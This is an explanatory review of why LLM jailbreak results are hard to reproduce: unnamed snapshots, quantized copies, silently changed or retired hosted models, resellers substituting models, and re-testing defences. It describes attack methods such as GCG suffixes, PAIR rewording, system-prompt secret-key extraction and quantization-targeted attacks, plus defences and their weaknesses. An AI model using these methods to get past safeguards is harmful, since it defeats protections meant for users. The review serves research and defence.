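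This is fair evidence that the attack works beyond the models originally tested, but it neither confirms nor contradicts the original figures. Young tested none of the three original targets and used DeepSeek V3.1 instead of GPT-4 as the attacker. Where the ASR was lower, the target may have been more resistant or the attacker less capable. A run on Llama 3.1 70B, which is open-weight, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

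DeepSeek V3.1 also served as the judge. Young compared its verdicts with those of another model, Llama Guard 3, on 500 conversations, and the two agreed on 78.8%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.537 (1 is perfect agreement). In 74 of the disagreements only DeepSeek labelled the response harmful, and in 32 only Llama Guard did. Young concludes that the reported ASRs may be slightly too high and argues that this strengthens the findings. But it weakens the claim that the attack still works, because a judge that labels too many responses harmful would make the attack look more successful than it is.

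Young released the modified code, the settings and the outcome of each of the 1,000 tests, so another team can compare its results request by request. It is less clear whether that team can check the judge's decisions, because the paper lists full conversation histories among the public data but also says that conversations with harmful content are available only in redacted form, on request, to credentialed researchers.

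## Unnamed model versions: what 72 security papers left out

Researchers who have the original prompts and working code still need to know which model to run them on. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security, and found that 62 lacked details needed to identify the models exactly. None of the 62 discussed the omission. The paper also tested how much results can differ between versions of a model with the same name.

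### The survey

Fifteen researchers searched eight leading conferences, four in security and four in software engineering, for papers from 2023 and 2024 whose main contribution depended on a language model. A keyword search found more than 1,000 candidates, which they narrowed to 72. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for nine common weaknesses and then compared their verdicts. A larger group settled the 25 of 648 verdicts that the two could not agree on.

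The most common weakness was model ambiguity, the team's term for giving too little information to identify the exact model. The reviewers marked it as present in 53 papers (73.6%) and partly present in nine (12.5%). Researchers were more open about some other weaknesses. For example, of the 15 papers that used a language model to label data without properly checking the labels, nine discussed the problem.

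The reviewers marked this weakness as present if a paper omitted even one required detail. The required details were the model's identifier, plus the snapshot for a hosted model or the repository version and numerical precision for an open-weight one. "Partly present" meant that details were missing for only some of the models. The 73.6% therefore combines papers that gave only "GPT-4" with papers that omitted a single detail, and the team does not report how many of each there were. The reviewers applied the rule fairly consistently. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect, the third highest of the nine weaknesses.

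The figure also isn't specific to jailbreak research. Nearly half of the papers used language models for security tasks, such as finding and repairing flaws in software. The rest dealt with the security and safety of the models themselves, though this group also included work on hate-speech moderation and phishing detection. The search left out machine-learning conferences such as ICML, where *Jailbreak Foundry* appeared. The team gives no separate rate of model ambiguity for each topic, so jailbreak papers may identify their models better or worse than the 72 did as a whole.

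Outsiders also can't easily check the count of 53. To avoid harming reputations, the team reports only totals and does not say which papers had which weaknesses, so anyone who doubts the count would have to review the papers again.

### Attacks on different snapshots

To measure the effect of not naming a snapshot, the team attacked ten snapshots of OpenAI models in July 2025, using a test from *Whispers in the Machine* (Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues, 2024). In this test, the system prompt contains a secret key and an instruction never to reveal it. An attack tries to extract the key, and succeeds if the exact key appears in the response.

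This test needs no judge, so judge errors cause none of the variation. But its attack success rates (ASRs) measure how often the model reveals a harmless string that the operator told it to protect, not how often it produces harmful content. Jailbreaks instead target refusals that the company trained into the model. A snapshot that rarely reveals the key might still answer dangerous requests, and the reverse is also possible.

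The team reports 16 types of attack and 1,000 trials per snapshot. The last two columns below apply Miller's method for two independent runs to the largest gap under each model name.

| Name | ASR by snapshot | Largest gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63% (gpt-3.5-turbo-1106), 16.11% (gpt-3.5-turbo-0125) | 11.5 points | 2.6 points |
| GPT-4 | 9.56% (gpt-4-0314), 8.05% (gpt-4-0613) | 1.5 points | 2.5 points |
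| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81% (gpt-4-1106-preview), 2.13% (gpt-4-0125-preview), 2.31% (gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09) | 0.5 points | 1.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 1.01% (gpt-4o-2024-05-13), 0.10% (gpt-4o-2024-08-06), 0.20% (gpt-4o-2024-11-20) | 0.9 points | Too few successes for this method |

The gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo is more than four times the margin, so sampling error cannot explain it. The later snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, was also more vulnerable. If a team measured an attack on that snapshot, added a defence and repeated the test on gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, the ASR could fall by about 70% even if the defence did nothing. Readers could not tell that the model had changed if the paper called both snapshots "GPT-3.5 Turbo".

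The published table gives only totals, so it does not show whether the later snapshot was weaker against most attacks or only a few. With 16 equally common attack types, one type that went from never working to always working would raise the overall ASR by about six points, so two such types could produce the whole gap.

The GPT-4o percentages correspond to about ten, one and two successes. Calling one snapshot ten times as vulnerable as another would be accurate but misleading. If two snapshots were equally vulnerable and the successes were independent, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would occur about once in 85 comparisons. That is some evidence of a real difference, but the successes may not be independent, since all ten could have come from a single type of attack. Evertz and colleagues describe the differences outside GPT-3.5 Turbo as smaller but still notable, but those for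 GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are within the range expected by chance.

### Open-weight models at reduced precision

Open-weight models do not change on a company's server, but people often run compressed copies of them. A model consists of billions of numbers called weights, each usually stored in 16 bits. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits so the model fits on a smaller computer. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how a widely used program does this. The program divides the weights into blocks, typically of 32, and chooses a step size s for each block. In the simplest version, it stores each weight w as the whole number q nearest to w/s and later approximates the weight as s × q.

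A weight stored in b bits can take 2^b possible values. For weights between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 2/(2^b − 1) apart, which is 0.008 with eight bits, 0.13 with four and 0.67 with two. Eight-bit copies therefore stay very close to the original, while two-bit copies are crude.

Evertz's team ran the secret-key test on three open-weight models at several levels of precision. For two of them, the team used files from both Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models, and TheBloke, an account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

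| Precision | CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | Llama 2 7B, Ollama | Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-bit | 69.52% | 67.35% | 1.61% | 13.88% | 32.33% |
| 3-bit | 40.95% | 70.41% | 8.05% | 17.35% | 22.59% |
| 4-bit | 15.49% | 58.16% | 4.02% | 29.59% | 16.87% |
| 5-bit | 18.61% | 62.24% | 6.04% | 25.51% | 18.37% |
| 6-bit | 15.69% | 61.22% | 6.64% | 7.24% | 11.35% |
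| 8-bit | 14.29% | 63.27% | 5.73% | 6.64% | 10.04% |
| Unreduced | 18.21% | 19.39% | 6.14% | 11.22% | 21.18% |

Under Ollama, the 2-bit version of CodeLlama 7B revealed the key in 69.52% of trials, compared with 18.21% for the unreduced model. At four bits and above, its attack success rate (ASR) stayed close to the unreduced figure. This fits the team's conclusion that heavily compressed models appear more vulnerable. But the 2-bit copy of Llama 2 from Ollama had the lowest ASR in the table. Extreme compression can damage a model's ability to produce coherent language, and a model that produces nonsense may fail to state the key even when it does not refuse.

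The TheBloke results for CodeLlama are harder to attribute to rounding. The attack success rate was 63.27% with eight-bit rounding and 19.39% without rounding, although eight-bit rounding changes the weights very little. Something else probably differed, such as how the software formatted the prompts. The paper calls TheBloke an inference engine, meaning a program that runs models, but TheBloke is an account that publishes model files, so it is unclear which program ran them.

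These CodeLlama figures also seem to come from far fewer than 1,000 trials. All seven percentages for the TheBloke files match whole numbers of successes out of 98 (for example, 66 out of 98 is 67.35%), and most cannot come from 1,000. The CodeLlama figures from Ollama match 994 trials. Both totals are divisible by 14 but not by 16, so these runs may have used 14 types of attack, the number in the 2024 study. With 98 trials, the margin of error for the difference between two compressed copies is about 13 points. Chance could explain the variation among the copies, but not the gap of about 40 points or more between each copy and the uncompressed model.

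A later study, *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026), measured harmful answers directly by sending 450 unsafe requests to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. A model judge classified 56.67% of the responses as compliant at the model's original precision and 77.56% at 4-bit precision. However, the share of incoherent responses, identified by their repetitiveness, rose from 3% to 42%. Some of the apparent compliance may therefore have been nonsense that the judge misclassified.

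The compression method can matter as well as the number of bits. Uncompressed, the larger Qwen3-4B complied with 14.67% of 300 requests. It complied with 19.00% after one kind of 4-bit compression (INT4) and 11.00% after another method (AWQ). The eight-point gap between the compressed versions exceeds the margin of about six points, but neither version differs clearly from the original.

Agnihotri and colleagues also built an attack to work on the INT4 version of Qwen3-4B but not on the unreduced one. On 426 new requests, it raised the INT4 model's rate of harmful compliance from 44.13% to 46.24%, while the unreduced model's rate fell from 35.92% to 32.63%. These rates are higher than those above partly because the researchers used a different judge. The effect is small, but a search aimed at one version can evidently produce a prompt that is less effective on another. A team that tried to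 reproduce such an attack on the wrong version could mistake the difference for an error in the original paper.

Compression is easy to overlook because it often does little harm to a model's general abilities. In Kurt's tests, even the smallest 3-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 65.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 69.5% for the uncompressed model. Similar benchmark scores do not guarantee similar behaviour under attack, though a researcher who sees such a small drop might reasonably treat the two as the same model.

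### Re-running a hate-speech detector

Evertz's team also tried to repeat a result from *Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to detect hateful tweets about new events and groups. The model answers a series of questions about each tweet, such as whether it mentions a target and insults that target, then decides whether the tweet is hateful. The paper gives exact version numbers for two supporting software packages but identifies the main model only as GPT-4, without naming a snapshot.

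The team rebuilt the detector and ran it with three OpenAI models on tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the attack on the US Capitol and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The published percentages match a test of 416 tweets, 156 of them hateful. Recall is the share of hateful tweets that the detector flagged, and precision is the share of flagged tweets that were hateful.

| Model | Hateful tweets flagged | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
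|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 128 of 156 | 82.05% | 87.07% | 88.70% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 96 of 156 | 61.54% | 88.07% | 82.45% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 64 of 156 | 41.03% | 95.52% | 77.16% |

The best model found twice as many hateful tweets as the worst. Accuracy hides much of this difference because most of the tweets were not hateful, and the models with a stricter definition of hate wrongly flagged fewer of those. The gpt-4-0613 snapshot classed one tweet insulting unvaccinated people as hate against a group. GPT-4.1 identified the insult but classed the tweet as merely toxic because it did not incite hatred or violence. The researchers think a better prompt could probably correct such differences.

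Only one of these models could have produced the original result, because the original paper appeared in December 2023, before OpenAI released gpt-4-0125-preview or GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 is also a separate model, not a snapshot of GPT-4. The range from 41% to 82% therefore shows how far a later team could go wrong by choosing a different model with "GPT-4" in its name, but not how much the result depended on which snapshot the original team used. A run on gpt-4-0314, which existed in 2023 and which Evertz's team used in the secret-key test, would have been better evidence of that.

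Even gpt-4-0613 did not match the recall of 92% to 99% that Vishwamitra and colleagues reported on tweets about the same three topics from the same periods. They may have used a different snapshot, but Evertz's team also changed the method by using GPT-4.1 mini to help select the terms given to the detector. Because the original snapshot is unnamed, nobody can tell whether the snapshot, the method or both caused the gap.

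The same problem can arise when a jailbreak study uses a hosted model as the judge, so a paper needs to identify its judge model as precisely as its target model.

### What a sufficient model description contains

Evertz and colleagues recommend that researchers release scripts that repeat the whole experiment. Where that is impossible, a paper should at least identify the model and its configuration, and state which parts others cannot reproduce. The team also asks researchers to limit their conclusions to the models they tested. For model descriptions, its guidelines amount to the following:

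| Detail | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Full snapshot name, such as o4-mini-2025-04-16 | Model name, repository and commit hash (a code for one saved version of the files) |
| Access | API or web interface, and the date | Where the files came from, and the date |
| Precision | Usually unknown to outsiders | Quantization level |
| Changes to the model | Any further training | Any further training |
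| Use | Prompt format, sampling settings and any processing of the responses | The same |

The access method matters because a company's web interface may add a system prompt or content filter that the API may not have. The date helps when a company changes a model but keeps its name.

A paper that tests a compressed model should name the format, such as Q4_0 or Q4_K_M, and preferably the exact file, because several formats can use the same number of bits. Kurt tested four different 4-bit formats of the same Llama model, some of which store extra information about each block of weights. Hugging Face's *CodeLlama 7B GGUF*, a download page for compressed copies of that model, lists more than one 3-bit file and describes the 2-bit file as "not recommended for most purposes". Readers need to know whether a high ASR comes from a copy that few people would use.

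Evertz's team followed its own advice well for the hosted models. It reports that the hate-speech test used gpt-4-0613 through the API on 31 July 2025, with a temperature of 1.0, the default system prompt and a context limit of 8,192 tokens. It lists the model's precision as undisclosed because the provider does not publish it and outsiders cannot determine it.

The descriptions of the open-weight models are less complete. The appendix has two rows for Llama 2 7B and none for CodeLlama, but one of the Llama 2 rows contains the identifier 8fdf8f752f6e, which Ollama lists as the 4-bit CodeLlama 7B file in Q4_0 format. The row gives that identifier for all seven levels of precision, so it does not identify the 2-bit file that produced the 69.52% result. A separate line for each file, such as "CodeLlama 7B, Q4_0, Ollama 8fdf8f752f6e", would have been enough to identify them.

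## Hosted models that change or disappear after publication

A paper can name the exact snapshot it tested and still be impossible to reproduce, because the company hosting the model can change the service or shut it down. Chao and colleagues saw this happen to results in their own archive, JailbreakBench. One attack they tested, GCG (Zou et al., 2023), adds a string of mostly meaningless text to each request. Chao's team found the strings by automated search on Vicuna, an open-weight model, and reused them unchanged on two OpenAI models. This transfer attack had a success rate of 47% against GPT-3.5 and 4% against GPT-4. After the team released the prompts, the rate against the GPT models fell to about 5% in a test on 5 June 2024. The researchers think safety patches are the likely reason.

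The paper gives a single figure for both models, and GPT-4's attack success rate (ASR) was already close to zero. If the 5% is an average and GPT-4's ASR had dropped to zero, GPT-3.5's would have been about 10%. GPT-3.5's ASR therefore fell by at least about 37 points on 100 requests, far more than chance could produce. The timing fits a response to the release, but the researchers had shared the prompts with leading AI companies before publication, so the change may have come earlier.

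### What a dated name covers

The GPT-3.5 target was gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, a dated snapshot. Such a name may well always refer to the same trained weights, but a hosted service also has a system prompt, filters on prompts and responses, and the software and hardware that run the model. The company can change any of these without changing the name, although users tend to assume that the name always refers to the same model.

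A filter alone could have caused a fall as large as the one in GCG's ASR. Chao's team tested a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model finds very improbable, as GCG's strings usually are. On Vicuna, whose weights cannot change, the filter cut GCG's ASR from 80% to 3%. OpenAI could have put a similar filter in front of an unchanged GPT-3.5, or it could have trained the model to refuse such prompts. Outsiders see only the final response, and a refusal can look the same either way. The difference matters for other results on that snapshot, because new weights could affect all of them, while a filter would mostly affect those for attacks that use similarly improbable text.

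The filter tests also give weak evidence that the GPT-3.5 service was unstable in other ways. A second attack, PAIR, uses a language model to reword each request in ordinary sentences, which a perplexity filter should let through. With the filter, PAIR's ASR stayed at 69% on Vicuna and fell only from 34% to 30% on GPT-4, but it fell from 71% to 17% on GPT-3.5. The service may have changed between the two runs. Alternatively, because PAIR tries many prompts and keeps one that worked, some of the original successes may have been lucky and did not repeat.

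### Updates, redirects and mistakes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early evidence that hosted models change. It compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow instructions to reason step by step. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task. These were labelled as different versions, so the study does not show that a dated snapshot changed.

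Companies still change which model a general name points to. Google switched gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), which mirrors Google's changelog.

Even a request for a specific model can be answered by a different one. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI began answering requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has twice as many parameters. Together AI listed the switch in its public changelog, but a researcher who kept using the old name might not have noticed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports this case along with several accidental changes. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded some of Claude's responses for weeks before anyone identified them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet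 4. Also in 2025, the version of Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts on three occasions, which its developer xAI blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. A jailbreak test run during one of these incidents would have measured a version of the service that existed only briefly.

### Why identical requests get different responses

Responses can also vary when nobody has changed anything. At temperatures above zero this is intended, but hosted models often give different responses to the same prompt even at temperature zero.

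*The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Horace He and others at Thinking Machines Lab, explains the main reason a hosted model can give different scores for the same input. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together in a batch. The model computes each token's score by adding many numbers, with rounding along the way, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result. If every step is rounded to three digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The software may use a different order for a different batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service at the time. The same batch would give the same scores each time, but a user cannot choose the batch.

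These differences are usually too small to matter. But if the two highest-scoring tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the scores can reverse their order, and the rest of the response may then differ. Above temperature zero, small changes in probability can also alter which token the model samples. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation was negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

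Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues measured how common near-ties are. They sent 20,000 very short prompts to each of nine open-weight models three times at temperature zero, mixed with simulated traffic from other users. Depending on the model, between 105 and 1,182 of the prompts (0.5% to 6%) produced more than one first token. Longer responses have more places to diverge: if each token had an independent 1% chance of changing, a 150-token response, the default length in JailbreakBench, would have a 78% chance of differing somewhere (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰).

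Most such differences would not change a judge's verdict, since a refusal in slightly different words is still a refusal. Chao's team found that open-weight models hosted by Together AI gave ASRs within one to three points of those from local copies. Variation may be larger on other tasks. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), earlier work, including *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), found that accuracy on the same test could vary by ten percentage points or more between runs at temperature zero. Random variation could therefore explain a small difference between an original jailbreak result and its reproduction, but it is unlikely to explain a fall from 47% to 5%.

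Companies could remove this source of variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that gives identical results whatever the batch, though it runs somewhat slower. But users of recent Claude models have less control than before. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature, and earlier versions reject non-default temperatures for Claude 4.7 and later models. Researchers therefore cannot repeat an experiment at temperature zero on those models.

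### Tests for a changed model

A second team that gets a different ASR needs to know whether the model has changed. Since 2024, researchers have developed statistical tests for this. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare responses from an API with responses from a trusted copy of the model. The tester sends both the same prompts several times and counts the positions at which two responses to a prompt have the same token or character. The distance between the two services is then

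D = A(copy, copy) + A(API, API) − 2 × A(copy, API),

where each A is the average agreement between pairs of responses from the named sources. If both run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, the tester can shuffle the responses between the two groups many times and recalculate it.

With 25 prompts and ten responses to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked versions of five open-weight models. It was better at detecting that a provider had swapped in a different model, with a power of 100% except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

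In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues checked 31 endpoints, each a model served by a particular company, for four Llama models. Eleven gave responses that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Researchers who test an open-weight model through a hosting company therefore lose much of the advantage of open weights, unless they also run the downloaded model themselves.

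Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model such as GPT-4, so they can check for changes only by comparing the service's current responses with earlier ones, if someone saved enough of them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheap way to do this, using the log probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely tokens. The researchers sent the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and averaged each token's log probability over repeated requests. A large shift in these averages suggests that the service has changed.

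Researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers hourly for more than four months in total and found 37 suspected changes, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

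The test found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is some evidence that OpenAI keeps its models stable, but monitoring of these endpoints totalled only 6.9 endpoint-years. If each endpoint changed at random at a rate of r times per year, the chance of seeing no changes would be e^(−6.9r), which falls below 5% only when r is above 0.43. The result is therefore compatible with each endpoint changing every two or three years. The test would also miss a new filter that blocks only suspicious prompts, which is the kind of change that matters most for jailbreaks, because the filter would not affect the response to "x".

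Most APIs do not return log probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a test that needs only the text and uses the near-ties described above. The tester finds short prompts for which the first token of the response varies at temperature zero, then sends them again later. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so one token appears every time. Three responses to one prompt are too few for a reliable check, because two equally likely tokens will give three identical responses 2 × (1/2)³ = 25% of the time. The researchers therefore averaged over five prompts and, on live services, looked for shifts that lasted at least four days.

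The second study found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days, including Together AI's switch from Mistral to Ministral. That is 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the earlier study. The two rates are hard to compare because the second study used a different test, on endpoints chosen partly for their low prices.

A provider that replaces the model for only some requests is harder to catch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a provider can do this for innocent reasons, such as heavy load on one model, but a dishonest provider could mix in another model's responses at random to evade tests. If a provider answered 10% of requests with another model, about ten responses in a 100-request jailbreak test would come from that model, which could shift the ASR by up to ten points.

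*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, aims to detect partial substitution, where a provider uses a different model for only some responses. It runs a trusted copy of the advertised model and measures how improbable each API response is under that copy. Different settings tend to shift the probabilities of all the responses together, so the test first finds the temperature that best fits the whole set and then counts the responses that remain very improbable. When a provider replaced 10% of 200 responses, the test's median power was 99% over 16 combinations of models and settings. But it almost never detected the substitution when the replacement was the previous release of the same model, served from the developer's own platform at default settings. Two older tests, including one by Gao and colleagues, had no power against 10% substitution once the researchers set them to tolerate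 the same range of legitimate settings.

| Test | What the tester compares with the API | Responses per check | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | A trusted copy, or the API's own earlier responses | 250 | 77.4% median power against compression and watermarks |
| Log probabilities, 2025 | The API's own earlier log probabilities | 10 | 0.915 on small changes to the weights |
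| Near-ties, 2026 | The API's own earlier responses at the lowest temperature | 15 | 0.9 on small changes to the weights |
| *API-TAIL*, 2026 | A trusted copy | 200 | 99% median power against 10% substitution |

The scores of 0.915 and 0.9 are the probability that the test gives a changed model a higher score for signs of change than an unchanged one, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing. The two tests used different sets of models and changes.

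None of these tests can show whether a closed model has changed if nobody saved a baseline. Jailbreak papers could provide one with little effort by including a few hundred dated responses to harmless prompts. But a service that passes the test may still treat jailbreak prompts differently than before. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends test prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a provider cannot single them out, but jailbreak prompts often look nothing like it.

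### Models bought from resellers

Some researchers use a model through an unofficial reseller, so they may never have tested the model they name. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services, which they call shadow APIs, in 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. The resellers offer lower prices and access from places such as China, Russia and Iran, where OpenAI does not provide its API.

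The team tested eight models from each of three resellers. They sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions and identified the known model whose responses were most similar, a method called fingerprinting. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5", for example, most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The method was right 96% of the time on services whose models the researchers knew, but it may be less accurate on resellers. Four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, which a reseller trying to save money would have little reason to supply.

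The resellers' results also differed from the official API's in jailbreak tests. The team used JailbreakBench's 100 requests and a judge that scored the harmfulness of each response. Under an attack called FlipAttack, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average harmfulness score was 0.90 through Google's official API and about 0.67 through each of the three resellers. A paper based on tests through a reseller would have made Google's model look safer than it was, and a second team using the official API might have wrongly suspected an error in the attack.

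The fingerprints of all three resellers' Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, so substitution may not explain this gap. The resellers might have used different settings or added a system prompt. A correct fingerprint is therefore weak evidence that a service behaves like the official one. Fingerprints can also be faked. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass fingerprinting tests as another model. Researchers may also be unable to repeat an experiment through the same reseller, since four of the 17 services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper.

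### Retirement

Companies retire most hosted models within a few years, and often much sooner. The independent tracker Killed by OpenAI lists gpt-4-0125-preview, the GPT-4 snapshot in JailbreakBench, among the models OpenAI has withdrawn. It also lists gpt-4-0314 and gpt-4-1106-preview, which Evertz's team compared in July 2025.

OpenAI says it normally gives at least six months' notice before withdrawing generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less, but may withdraw preview models with as little as two weeks' notice. According to its schedule, however, it gave only three months' notice for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it will shut them down on 14 January 2027.

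Anthropic now promises 60 days' notice before it retires a model, down from at least six months in the autumn 2024 edition of its *Model Deprecations* page. In practice, it gave two months' notice for Claude 1 in September 2024, about six months for Claude Opus 3 in June 2025 and two months for Claude Opus 4.1 in June 2026.

Google's *Gemini deprecations* lists the earliest possible shutdown date for each stable model. For Gemini 2.0 Flash this was February 2026, a year after release, but AI Tools History Archive's *AI API deprecations and model retirements* records the actual shutdown on 1 June. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced further retirements on 1 December 2026, along with "automatic routing" for models including Gemini 2.5. If this means that a newer model will answer requests for an old one, it could mislead researchers more than a shutdown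 would, because they would get a normal response from the wrong model instead of a visible failure.

| Company | Advance notice | Recent and coming retirements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Normally six months, less for specialised and preview models | GPT-5 and o3 snapshots on 11 December 2026, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027 |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026 |
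| Google | Publishes an earliest shutdown date | Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, Gemini 2.5 models announced on 1 December 2026 |

These dates limit how long anyone can check the adversarial poetry study of November 2025. GPT-5 nano produced no harmful content in response to the 20 hand-written poems, but OpenAI will shut it down on 11 December 2026. If Icaro Lab releases the poems after that, outsiders will have no ordinary way to test the 0% result. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which complied with all 20, may also be shut down. Claude Haiku 4.5 has passed Anthropic's earliest retirement date for it, 15 October 2026, so Anthropic could withdraw it with 60 days' notice.

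A company can retire a model without deleting it. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers "lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies" and has committed to preserving the weights of its models long term. It hopes to make past models available again but gives no date. OpenAI makes no such commitment on its page, but says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. For now, a preserved model helps with reproduction only if the company agrees to run the experiment or let someone else run it.

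### Permission to test

A second team also needs permission to attack a hosted model. Companies' terms of use commonly forbid getting around safeguards, and a company may suspend an account that sends many harmful requests, which some attacks require. In Chao's tests on GPT-4, PAIR used an average of 51 queries per request, or about 5,100 for all 100 requests. An attack based on random search used about 1,000 per request, or 100,000 in all. If the original prompts are public, a second team can test them with only 100 queries, but the company may by then recognise those exact prompts.

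*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies voluntarily promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith (a legal safe harbour) and not to suspend their accounts for it (a technical safe harbour). The paper supports companies' own programmes, such as early access for selected testers and free computing credits, but argues that researchers also need protection that is less under the companies' control. This matters particularly for replication, because a company has little incentive to approve a team that wants to confirm a weakness in its product. However, a safe harbour would not restore access to a retired model or require a company to disclose that it had added a filter.

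Some of the most capable models are open only to approved users, which is known as structured access. In August 2026, OpenAI split Daybreak, its programme for approved cybersecurity defenders, into two tiers, Blue and Red, according to its *Changelog*. Users must set up Daybreak access before they can use GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November. Daybreak is for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities in authorised work, and approval does not clearly cover testing the model's own safeguards. If an approved organisation published a jailbreak of GPT-6 Cyber, other researchers would need OpenAI's approval to try to reproduce it.

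## Re-testing published defences

One harmful response is enough to show that a jailbreak works. A claim that a defence works covers every prompt an attacker might send, including prompts nobody has written yet, and no experiment can try them all. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a test can show a defence is broken but can never prove it is robust.

For a defence D, the number that matters is the worst case, which is the highest attack success rate (ASR) that any attack A can reach against it:

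worst-case ASR(D) = max over A of ASR(A, D).

Every attack researchers try gives a lower bound on this maximum. If the best attack so far succeeds on 10% of requests, the maximum could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

To check a defence fairly, a second team needs the defence, including its settings and any trained filters. It also needs an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of that defence. The original team can share the defence, but the second team usually has to invent the attack, so the result depends on the second team's skill and budget. Two competent teams can get very different attack success rates for the same defence without either making a mistake.

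The re-test should also include harmless requests, because a defence that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Chao and colleagues sent 100 harmless requests to two open-weight models, with and without each defence, and found that the defences added few refusals. Llama 2 refused more than 60% of the requests even without a defence, which may partly explain why several attacks failed on it.

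### Three defences in JailbreakBench

Chao's team wrote its own versions of several published defences for JailbreakBench, its public archive of jailbreak results.

SmoothLLM makes ten copies of a prompt and randomly changes 10% of the characters in each. The model answers all ten, a judge labels the responses, and the defence returns one that agrees with the majority. A jailbreak prompt found by automated search often stops working when a few characters change, while an ordinary question usually remains readable. All four of SmoothLLM's creators were on Chao's team, so this version is probably faithful to the original, but the test was not independent.

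The perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text, uses a second language model to estimate the probability pᵢ of each of the prompt's n tokens, given the tokens before it. It then calculates

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ).

If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. The filter blocks prompts above a chosen threshold.

Erase-and-Check deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to 20. A safety filter checks the full prompt and every shortened version, and the defence blocks the prompt if any of them is flagged. This gives a rare mathematical guarantee. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the attack fails whenever the filter flags that request. The guarantee does not cover longer additions or changes elsewhere in the prompt.

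### Results from replayed prompts

The team tested these defences in 2024 by taking the prompts that each attack had produced for an undefended model and sending them unchanged to the same model with a defence added. The table shows some of the results, along with those for a much simpler defence that replaces words with synonyms.

| Target and attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter | Erase-and-Check | Synonyms |
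|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, random search | 78% | 56% | 70% | 10% | 5% |
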